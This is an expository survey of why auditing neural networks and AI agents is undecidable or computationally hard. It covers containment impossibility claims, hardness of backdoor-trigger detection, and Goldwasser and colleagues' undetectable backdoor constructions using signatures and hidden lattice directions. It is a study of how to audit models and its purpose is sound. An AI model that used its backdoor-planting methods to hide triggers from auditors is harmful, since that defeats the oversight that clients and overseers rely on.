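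Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers are also Turing-complete. In their construction, each generated item records one step of a Turing machine. An attention layer reads the current square of the tape by finding the last step at which the machine visited that square and copying what the machine wrote there. The network needs position numbers of unlimited precision to distinguish arbitrarily many steps. With fixed precision, it can distinguish only a limited number, and Pérez and colleagues show that their transformers are then no longer Turing-complete.

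Undecidability can arise even if a transformer generates nothing. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study encoders, which read an input, give one answer and stop. They ask whether any input makes a given encoder answer "accept". If inputs can have any length, no algorithm can decide this for every encoder, even when the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. As with W, any single input is easy to check, but there are infinitely many of them. The proof uses a tiling problem, in which the input lists the tiles of a pattern and the encoder checks that they fit together. Sälzer and colleagues also prove that the question becomes decidable if input length is limited or if the encoder stores every number in a fixed number of bits, though deciding it can still take an impractical amount of computation.

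Deployed language models meet both conditions. Each has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once, and fixed precision. Cui and colleagues point out that most proofs of Turing-completeness let one or both of these grow with the input, so those proofs describe a family of ever larger models instead of a single trained one. For example, the transformer in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) needs only fixed precision, but its window has to grow with the memory of the machine it simulates.

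Cui and colleagues argue that what a fixed model can compute depends mostly on the software that decides which text goes into its context window. They compare several arrangements. If the software replaces older text with a short summary, the whole system has a constant amount of memory and cannot even check whether two long strings are the same. If the window slides along the text while the model adds new tokens at the end, the memory is proportional to the length of the input. If the model can read and write an unlimited external memory, the system can be Turing-complete.

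Transformers with a sliding window are not Turing-complete, yet some of their properties are undecidable. Given a row of n marks as input, W runs M for n steps. In that time M can visit at most about n squares of its tape, so W needs only memory proportional to its input. By Cui and colleagues' result, for every M there is a fixed transformer with a sliding window that behaves like W. An auditor can work out what such a system does on any one input, but no algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether some input makes it misbehave.

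### Agents with memory and tools

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) added an external memory to Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing the model's weights. At each step, a simple program fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model, and stored the values that the model's reply assigned. Schuurmans wrote prompts that made this loop simulate a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine. This machine has only 15 states and two symbols, so Schuurmans could check the model's reply to every prompt that could arise. Without the memory, the model can respond to only finitely many inputs.

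AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, often have such a memory and can also write and run programs. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) attribute the undecidability to this combination. Their main example is an agent with a simple policy, which is to run a program p on the user's input, run a dangerous program q if p finishes, and then stop. An auditor can understand this policy completely and still be unable to predict whether the agent will ever run q, because that depends on whether p halts. They also show that safety becomes decidable, though still intractable in the worst case, if the agent's context, values and running time are all bounded.

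Where an algorithm can decide whether any input makes a system misbehave, it may be far too slow to use.

| System | What has no limit | Does an algorithm exist that is always right? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network with digital inputs of fixed size | nothing | yes |
| Recurrent network with fixed precision | length of input | yes |
| Recurrent network with unlimited precision | precision and running time | no |
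| Transformer encoder with fixed precision | length of input | yes |
| Transformer encoder whose precision grows with the input | length of input and precision | no |
| Language model that summarises older text | length of input | yes |
| Language model with a sliding window | length of input | no |
| Agent with external memory | memory | no |
| Agent with limits on context, values and running time | nothing | yes |

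Any real agent has a finite disk and runs for a finite time, so strictly speaking it belongs in the last row. The same is true of any laptop that runs antivirus software, so Cohen's theorem applies to agents about as well as it applies to ordinary computers. Auditing only the model's weights avoids undecidability, but it does not cover the programs that the agent may later write and run.

### What the published impossibility claims assume

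Several papers use computability theory to argue that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) considers a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people in practically every field. The paper defines containment as predicting whether a program will harm humans and blocking it if so. Its theorem does not rule out limiting what a program can reach while it runs, which requires no prediction.

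Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is the familiar reduction from the halting problem, with harm in place of infection. It uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine and an input, runs the machine on that input, and harms humans if the machine halts. To extend the result to superintelligence in general, they assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that it may receive any input from the world. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, but they think such restrictions would make a system useless for problems like epidemics and climate change.

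Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge accepted the theorem but rejected this conclusion in their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They wrote that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers want to know about particular programs. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. They added that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

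The first part of this reply is correct, and it matters for auditors, who usually examine one model at a time. But HaltHarm is itself a single program, and no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether it leads to harm. Some programs are also very hard to prove safe. Pérez-Acle describes one that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is an open problem, is true. Pérez-Acle also proves that any set of rules that never clears an unsafe program will fail to clear some safe program about as long, in bits, as the rules themselves. So a proof about one program is often possible, but nothing guarantees that an auditor's methods will find it. A feedforward network with fixed-size digital inputs is different, because checking every input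 would always yield a proof.

The second part of the reply has held up less well in practice. Designers could still build systems that do not run arbitrary programs, but many current agents routinely write and run code.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagrees with Alfonseca and colleagues from within computability theory. Fox argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding whether machines are contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. This removes one general argument for impossibility but supplies no decision method, and a direct reduction like HaltHarm may still prove a particular trait undecidable. Fox assumes that no physical device can compute more than a Turing machine can, an upper limit that a feedforward network satisfies. But proving a question undecidable requires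 systems powerful enough to produce hard instances of it, and a feedforward network with a fixed input size is not powerful enough.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, distinguishes more carefully between types of model. Agarwal argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (running in polynomial time). The first of the two theorems behind this argument states that exact verification is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal places deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision, in the NP-hard case, so the obstacle for them is the computing time that verification needs.

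Agarwal's second theorem is that a fast and sound verifier must refuse some aligned models, because it can test only finitely many inputs. The example is a model that outputs 1 when its input x is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that never tests that interval cannot tell them apart. But a white-box auditor could read the threshold, so the theorem limits only auditors with black-box access. Agarwal's own experiment applies a white-box method, interval bound propagation, which uses the weights to calculate a range for the output over a whole region of inputs. On a small network, the method certified a region covering 49 per cent of the intended safe area without testing the region's infinitely many points one by one.

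*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite system, but argues that an artificial general intelligence needs a guarantee covering every possible finite configuration of hardware. No algorithm can provide that guarantee, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. This is because, as with W, each configuration is finite but there is no limit on its size. An auditor who examines one trained network on known hardware does not need such a guarantee.

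Gumbau Mezquita argues for the wider guarantee on the grounds that an advanced system may rewrite itself. The paper proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether a safety property will survive the next change. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This conclusion goes further than the theorem. A program that rewrites itself every day to switch between two harmless greetings never stops changing what it computes, but it is easy to prove that it will always be safe. A network that keeps learning after release is harder to analyse, but if it has a fixed number of weights, each stored with fixed precision, it can take only finitely many forms.

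## How hard is an exact audit of a finite network?

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so an exact audit of the image classifier can cover large groups of inputs at once instead of running all 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. But deciding whether any input leads to a bad output is NP-complete, and deciding whether a backdoor trigger exists is even harder under a standard assumption.

### Guessing which nodes are active

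*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies the reachability problem. Given a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether any input that meets the input conditions produces an output that meets the output conditions. For the bank, the input condition could be that the income does not cover the loan, and the output condition could be that the score is at least 1.

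A ReLU node is active if the sum inside it is above zero, and it then outputs that sum unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the auditor assumes which nodes are active, every remaining calculation is linear, and so are the conditions that make the assumption true. The auditor can then look for a bad input by solving a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities, which takes polynomial time. A set of active nodes for which the program has a solution is therefore a short proof that a bad input exists, which puts the question in NP. An auditor who doesn't know which set to check may have to try all 2ᵏ sets in a network with k ReLU nodes.

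Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the bad input itself could serve as the proof. That works when the input consists of yes-or-no fields, but an input made of real numbers might need too many digits to write down, and they did not rule this out. Sälzer and Lange's proof avoids the problem.

### Writing a formula as a network

To prove that the question is also NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange turn satisfiability formulas into networks. The formula from Spinellis's virus, "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", makes a small example. It has two clauses, "x₀ or x₁" and "not x₀", and both must be true. A slightly simplified version of the construction uses six ReLU nodes, and x₀ and x₁ can be any real numbers from 0 to 1:

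- h₁ = ReLU(0.5 − x₀) and h₂ = ReLU(x₀ − 0.5)
- h₃ = ReLU(0.5 − x₁) and h₄ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5)
- h₅ = ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁)
- h₆ = ReLU(x₀)
- y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − h₅ − h₆

The sum h₁ + h₂ is the distance between x₀ and 0.5, so it reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when x₀ is 0 or 1. The sum h₃ + h₄ is the same distance for x₁. Node h₅ penalizes breaking the clause "x₀ or x₁", and h₆ penalizes breaking "not x₀".

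| x₀ | x₁ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | h₅ | h₆ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The output can reach 1 only if each input is 0 or 1 and neither clause adds a penalty. So some input gives y = 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2n + m ReLU nodes, so an exact auditor that was fast on every ReLU network would be a fast algorithm for satisfiability.

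In the same network, a guess about which nodes are active can lead to an answer. Suppose the auditor guesses that h₁ and h₄ are active and the other four nodes are not. Then y simplifies to (0.5 − x₀) + (x₁ − 0.5), or x₁ − x₀. With both inputs between 0 and 1, y equals 1 only at x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1, which also fits the guess. There are 64 possible guesses for six nodes, and about 10¹⁸ for 60.

Robustness certification asks the opposite question, whether every input in some region gets an acceptable output. It is therefore co-NP-complete.

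### Small networks are hard too

The example has a single hidden layer and one output, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem is NP-complete for networks with at most four nodes per layer, if the number of layers can grow.

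Limiting the number of inputs makes an exact audit easier. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. With one hidden layer of n nodes and d inputs, there are at most about nᵈ regions. For 1,000 nodes, this bound is 10⁹ with three inputs and 10³⁰ with ten. An auditor can list the regions and check each one, which takes polynomial time if the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this simple method is close to the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. It also shows that estimating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so accepting this kind of approximation does not make the audit easy.

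Bournez and colleagues also connect these results to undecidability by feeding the output of a network four nodes wide back in as its next input, as happens when a network controls a machine step by step. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine if its arithmetic is exact. Two of its values store the tape and the Turing machine's state, using the base-4 encoding from the earlier proofs about recurrent networks. Another value rises permanently above zero if the simulation reads a digit that no valid tape contains, so starting points that don't encode a tape cannot give a false result.

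How hard it is to check whether such a system can reach a bad state within T steps depends on T. If T is no larger than the length of the problem's description, the question is NP-complete. If the description gives T as an ordinary number, T can be far larger than that length, since 20 digits are enough to write 10¹⁹. The question is then complete for NEXP, a class in which even the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. With no limit on T, the question is undecidable.

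### Asking whether a trigger exists

An auditor looking for a backdoor wants to know whether a single trigger works across many inputs, not just whether one bad input exists. Wurm defines a trigger as a patch, a set of fixed values that overwrite certain input fields. Given a network, the fields, a finite alphabet of values for them, a region of inputs and a target class, the problem is to decide whether some patch makes the network output the target class for every input in the region.

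In the three-node loan network, a patch covering the two irrelevant digits x₂ and x₃ can take four values. Three of them leave the decision to the applicant's income, but (1, 1) forces approval whatever the income, so it is a trigger. If the patch covered x₁ instead, the value 1 would also force approval, but the bank wants that result because x₁ = 1 means the income covers the loan. A trigger in Wurm's sense is therefore suspicious only if the fields it covers should not decide the outcome.

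The definition also leaves out some backdoors, because Wurm's patch is the same for every input. In the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the key holder can choose a different change for each input.

Wurm proves that the trigger problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The problem is in this class because one can guess the patch and then ask a robustness verifier whether every input that carries it gets the target class. To prove hardness, Wurm starts from a problem already known to be complete for Σ₂ᴾ. Given a logical formula whose variables are split into two groups, the problem is to decide whether some choice of values for one group makes the formula false whatever the values in the other.

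The proof turns the formula into a network with two scores. One is the number of clauses that the input satisfies, and the other is a constant, 0.5 less than the total number of clauses. The network outputs the target class when the constant is higher, which happens whenever at least one clause fails.

For "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the constant is 1.5. Let x₀ be the patch and x₁ the rest of the input:

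- With x₀ = 0, the input x₁ = 1 satisfies both clauses and scores 2, so the network does not output the target class. This patch is not a trigger.
- With x₀ = 1, the clause "not x₀" fails whatever x₁ is. The score never exceeds 1, so the network always outputs the target class, and this patch is a trigger.

Wurm must also handle values of x₁ between 0 and 1. The network's design ensures that an input with such a value never scores higher than the input it rounds to, so these values cannot interfere with a trigger.

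### Why robustness checks are not enough

Once the auditor picks a patch, the remaining question is about robustness, which existing verifiers can handle. But 60 yes-or-no fields allow 2⁶⁰ patches, and checking each one would take far too long. An auditor might hope to choose a few informative checks instead, perhaps on modified versions of the network.

Wurm's result makes it very unlikely that a polynomial number of robustness checks, plus polynomial-time work between them, can always settle the trigger problem. The problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, so such a method would also settle every other problem at that level. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, and all its higher levels would contain only problems that this method can solve. Wurm calls backdoor detection "provably harder" than robustness certification, but the proof assumes that the hierarchy does not collapse, which is widely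 believed and still unproved.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) presents a practical procedure for what Wurm considers essentially the same problem. The procedure tries to verify that no trigger reaches a given success rate, using statistical sampling and abstract interpretation, which calculates with whole sets of inputs at once. In the paper's experiments, it either verified that a network had no such backdoor or generated a trigger. This is compatible with Wurm's theorem, which rules out only methods that are always exact and need few checks.

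The hardness proof requires patch values to come from a finite alphabet. If they can be any real numbers, the attacker can set a variable to exactly 0.5, which makes the network treat both the variable and its negation as false. In Wurm's example, the formula is "u or not u or u", and the network compares the number of satisfied clauses with 0.5. The patches u = 0 and u = 1 both score 1, so neither is a trigger. But the patch u = 0.5 scores 0 and forces the target class on every input, even though the formula is true whether u is true or false.

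The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ, but nobody knows whether it is complete for that level, so it may be easier than the finite version. Digital images have a finite set of pixel values, so the finite version is closer to what an auditor of an image classifier faces, but some detection tools search for triggers as if pixel values were continuous. Wurm suggests that this could explain why such tools report triggers that nobody planted. The hypothesis is reasonable, but his only evidence for it is a formula built for the purpose.

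### When the weights are uncertain

In all these problems, the auditor knows the weights exactly. But the network that runs may have different weights, because analog chips store them imprecisely and memory faults can change them. Wurm therefore asks whether any weights within a given tolerance could make the network produce a bad output.

Uncertain weights make the equations nonlinear, because each node then multiplies two unknowns instead of multiplying an unknown value by a known weight. For example, if an input of 1 passes through a connection with weight p and then one with weight q, the output is pq, and requiring an output of 1 forces q to equal 1/p. By combining such products with sums, Wurm can encode hard problems about polynomial equations.

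He proves that the question is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that can be reduced to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This class contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds even for networks with no activation function, which are easy to verify exactly if the weights are known. Tighter tolerances do not remove the difficulty, even if they shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some weights to appear on two connections, as weights in image-processing networks often do. The case where each weight appears only once is open.

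Wurm classifies several other properties the same way. Each ReLU node contributes a few linear equations and inequalities, so a short formula describes a network with fixed weights. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the level of a question about such a formula depends on how often the question switches between "there exists" and "for all".

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
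| Does any input in a region give a bad output? | there exists an input | NP-complete |
| Is every output in a region acceptable? | for all inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of certain secret fields? | for all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the score? | for all pairs of inputs | co-NP-complete |
| Does some patch from a finite alphabet force the target class? | there exists a patch, for all inputs | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
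| Does some real-valued patch force the target class? | there exists a patch, for all inputs | in Σ₂ᴾ, hardness open |
| Does every input have a small change that flips its class? | for all inputs, there exists a change | at most the second level, hardness open |
| Can weights within a tolerance give a bad output? | there exist weights and an input | ∃ℝ-complete |

The question about small changes is closest in form to the backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe, because in both the change can differ from input to input. But the answer would probably also be "yes" for most inputs to many honestly trained networks, so it would be weak evidence of tampering.

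### Rounding and noise

Real networks represent values with a fixed number of bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying such networks can be PSPACE-hard, and concluded that it is harder than verifying networks with exact arithmetic. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer show that verification remains NP-complete if the network's weights are already in the format that the hardware uses, so finite precision alone does not make verification harder.

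The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the auditor can also specify conditions on individual bits of the inputs and outputs, and if the number of bits per value is part of the problem, written as an ordinary number. Seven digits are then enough to specify values a million bits long, so even writing down one bad input may take exponentially more space than stating the problem. Alsmann and colleagues prove this for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponents have a fixed size. For general floating-point numbers, they show only that the problem lies between PSPACE and NEXP. A bank that audits a network in the 32-bit format the network runs in faces the NP-complete version.

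In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) examines whether hard networks depend on precisely matched weights and would become easy to verify with a little random noise. An adversary chooses any network, and then every weight and bias receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, before rounding. Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier can have a polynomial average running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

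The proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them unsatisfied. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. For a formula with 600 clauses, the network's maximum output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 otherwise. A threshold of 190 separates the two cases with a margin of 10 on each side. By Soltanalian's bounds, the noise shifts the output by at most about 5 on average, so it almost never changes the correct verdict. The margin and the bound on the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the argument also works for larger networks.

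### What the worst case leaves open

Research on computer viruses has produced similar results. Spinellis showed that detecting a mutating virus of limited length is decidable but NP-complete. Bueno, Compton and colleagues, in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, studied how hard it is to detect whether a program unpacks hidden code, as some malware does. The problem is undecidable for programs with unlimited resources. With limited memory, it is decidable, but their algorithm would run for far longer than the lifetime of the universe. With limited time, it is NP-complete. The NP-completeness proof uses a program that reads an assignment of true and false values and unpacks its hidden code only if they satisfy a stored formula, much as y reaches 1 only on a satisfying input.

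Bueno and colleagues argue that researchers should not take "NP-complete" to mean "impossible". They point to hardware verification, where engineers check that a chip can never enter a forbidden state. In the early 1980s, tools could handle about 16 one-bit memory elements. By 2013 they could handle around 5,000, because researchers had found better ways to search and to reason about many states together. The underlying problem is still at least as hard as any in NP.

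An individual network may likewise be easy to audit, since NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Soltanalian notes that one cannot predict from the noise theorem how verifiers will perform on networks trained on real data. He adds that fast methods may exist for special architectures or for networks in which few nodes can switch between active and inactive. Verification tools already give exact answers for some trained networks.

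Chip designers usually want verification to succeed, so the comparison with chips is less reassuring when a network's supplier is hiding a backdoor and wants verification to fail. But to produce hard networks on demand, together with a working trigger, the supplier would need average-case hardness, which the theorems here don't establish.

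## What do the undetectable-backdoor theorems prove?

A supplier can use cryptography to produce hard-to-audit networks on demand and keep a working trigger for each. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems about this. The first covers every kind of model but assumes that auditors can only query it. The second holds even against auditors who read every weight, but only for a type of network with a single hidden layer. Both theorems assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Later constructions cover deeper networks under other restrictions.

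### What the definition compares

The definition compares a backdoor with *Train*, the honest training procedure that the client asked for. A backdoor consists of two procedures, called *Plant* and *Activate* here. Plant trains the backdoored classifier and returns the secret key, and Activate uses the key to change an input by no more than a fixed distance. In the bank's case, the supplier promises to run Train, secretly runs Plant, and sells applicants the use of Activate.

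A detector that flags 60 per cent of Plant's classifiers and 5 per cent of Train's has a distinguishing advantage of 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. For the backdoor to be undetectable, every polynomial-time detector's advantage must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. The security parameter n is a quantity the supplier can raise, such as the length of the key. The standard is this strict because an auditor who examined thousands of models from one supplier could combine many weak hints into a reliable verdict.

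Measuring accuracy on test data is one way to detect backdoors, so an undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower a classifier's accuracy. Inputs that trigger it must also be extremely rare in ordinary data.

A detector in this definition receives either query access to a model or the full model, but no examples of doctored inputs. The theorems therefore do not cover a bank that has obtained a doctored loan form.

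### Hiding a trigger behind a signature

In the loan form with 60 irrelevant fields, a single node checks for one secret way of filling them in, and anyone who reads its weights learns the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues start from a variation in which the network divides the fields into groups, and a secret key specifies whether each group must have an odd or even number of "yes" answers. With 60 groups, a form passes by chance with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, but the key holder can make any form pass by changing at most one field per group.

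The proof that this backdoor is hidden from an auditor who can only send queries relies on no unproved assumption. A million queries have about a one in a trillion chance of triggering it. But an auditor who reads the network can work out the secret, and so can anyone who collects enough doctored forms.

Digital signatures remove both weaknesses, so neither the weights nor the doctored forms let anyone produce a new working input. A signature scheme has two keys. The owner keeps the signing key and uses it to turn any message into a signature, a string of bits that fits that message. The verification key, which can be public, lets anyone check whether a signature fits a message but gives no practical help in making one.

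Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but any efficient algorithm has only a vanishing probability of reversing it when the input is random. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows how to recover the primes from the product quickly on an ordinary computer.

The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the message specifies. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model. To doctor a form, the key holder writes in the desired answer and a matching signature, which changes at most n + 1 fields if signatures are n bits long.

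Inputs that activate the backdoor exist, since the key holder can sign any message. But finding one without the signing key amounts to forging a signature. If signatures were 256 bits long, an auditor trying every possible signature for a single message would have to check about 10⁷⁷ strings.

A short proof shows that a query-only auditor fails. As long as no query contains a valid signature, every answer matches the original model's, so the auditor learns nothing about the backdoor. An auditor with a noticeable advantage in telling the two models apart must therefore submit a valid signature noticeably often. Anyone could then run that auditor, watch its queries and pick out a forged signature, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

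The signature theorem applies to every training procedure, provided that inputs are long enough to hold a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rule out detecting the backdoor by reading the model's weights. They also describe a lattice-based version that looks more like a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable.

Even an auditor who recognises the signature checker cannot use it to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The bank could reasonably refuse a loan classifier because it contains a signature checker, but it could not show the supplier a bad decision caused by the backdoor.

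The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that seeing doctored inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The formal definition considers an attacker who has the model and can also send inputs of their choice to Activate and study the results. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to Activate makes almost no difference to the attacker's chance of finding a new pair of nearby inputs with opposite answers. The definition compares chances instead of requiring the attacker to fail, because a model may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. Non-replicability protects the supplier's business, since a customer who has bought one doctored form cannot use it to make another for a friend.

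### A hidden direction in random weights

To escape an auditor who reads the weights, a dishonest trainer must make them look like honest ones. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for random Fourier features, a training method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer. The weights into each hidden node are a list g of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and training never changes them. On input x, the node outputs

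cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)),

where ⟨g, x⟩ is what you get by multiplying the matching entries of g and x and adding up the products, and b is a random number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights. The classifier's answer is the sign, plus or minus, of the weighted sum of the hidden values.

The dishonest trainer picks a secret list s, as long as the input, and draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus a half, such as 2.5 or −1.5. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds s to the input. Each cosine then moves by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses its sign. Two nodes are enough to show the arithmetic:

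| Node | ⟨g, x⟩ + b | Value on x | ⟨g, s⟩ | Value on x + s | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.5 | −0.81 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 | −0.8 |

The weighted sum is 0.73 on x and −0.73 on x + s, so the answer flips. The same happens with any number of nodes and any output weights. The theorem assumes that no valid input has a weighted sum too close to zero, because the products ⟨g, s⟩ are not exact half-integers and these small errors could prevent a flip when the sum is near zero.

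Plotted as points, honest weight lists form a round cloud. The planted lists lie in thin parallel layers along the direction of s, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With 100 inputs, the construction can put neighbouring layers a twentieth of a standard deviation apart. When the points are projected onto almost any other direction, the layers blur into an ordinary bell curve. Even along s, the overall spread is close to that of honest weights, so detectors that look for directions with unusual variance find nothing. But an auditor who knew s could compute ⟨g, s⟩ for every node and see the half-integers.

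The trainer can also keep the change to the input small by letting s affect only a few entries. If the input has 10,000 entries, s could have 100 non-zero ones. The proof then guarantees only that finding s is as hard as a 100-dimensional version of the problem, so making the trigger less conspicuous weakens the guarantee.

Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input and its doctored version can subtract one from the other to get s, then use s to flip the answer on other inputs. An auditor with such a pair could do the same subtraction to prove that somebody rigged the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both non-replicable and undetectable to white-box auditors.

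### Turning a detector into a lattice algorithm

The proof shows that a successful detector would solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Suppose D is an efficient detector that flags 60 per cent of backdoored networks and 5 per cent of clean ones. Someone hands us a batch of weight lists and asks whether they come from the normal distribution or from the pancakes. We can use D to answer:

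1. Use the lists as the hidden weights of a network, and choose the values of b at random.
2. Train the output weights in the honest way.
3. Give D the finished network with all its weights, and the training data too.
4. Answer "pancakes" if D flags the network, and "normal" if it doesn't.

Steps 1 and 2 are exactly what Train does if the lists are normal, and exactly what Plant does if they are pancakes. We therefore answer "pancakes" for 60 per cent of pancake batches and 5 per cent of normal ones, so our advantage is 0.55, the same as D's. The only extra work is one training run.

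The pancake problem is a close variant of continuous learning with errors (LWE). LWE is a problem about a secret hidden in many linear equations, each with a small random error. In the continuous version, the coefficients come from a normal distribution. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) proves that an efficient algorithm for continuous LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems.

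A lattice is the set of points reached by adding and subtracting whole multiples of some given vectors (lists of numbers). The vectors (4, 1) and (7, 2), for example, generate a lattice that contains the much shorter vector 2 × (4, 1) − (7, 2) = (1, 0). Short vectors like this are easy to find in two dimensions. In high dimensions, nobody knows an efficient way to find even approximately the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice, with or without a quantum computer.

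This step shows hardness for randomly drawn instances, which worst-case results such as Wurm's do not cover. An algorithm that succeeds on randomly drawn pancakes would solve these lattice problems for every lattice. So if the problems are hard for even some lattices, a supplier can draw weights at random and expect the resulting network to be hard to audit.

Because Bruna and colleagues' argument uses a quantum computer, Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms too. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later reduced ordinary LWE to continuous LWE. It also includes hardness results for classical computers and for secrets with few non-zero entries.

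### One-layer ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar proof for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The hidden weights are again random and untrained, and the network answers "yes" if the average of its hidden values is above a threshold. The dishonest trainer makes the weights vary more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input's features. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the sums inside the nodes. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, a wider spread raises the average and pushes it over the threshold. As in the three-node loan network, the trigger only turns "no" into "yes".

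Detecting such a direction is known as sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, and its assumed hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture. Among 10,000 people, where each pair are friends with probability one half, the largest group of mutual friends will almost certainly have fewer than 30 members. If 60 people are then chosen at random and all made friends with each other, an exhaustive search would find this planted group. But *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, a 2026 paper, notes that despite decades of effort, no known polynomial-time algorithm works once the planted group grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people.

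In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), the conjecture is that even algorithms allowed somewhat more than polynomial time have an advantage of at most one third in telling graphs with a planted group from graphs without one. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of undetectability requires the advantage to be vanishingly small, so this version of the conjecture would not be enough on its own to make the ReLU backdoor undetectable.

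### How firm the assumptions are

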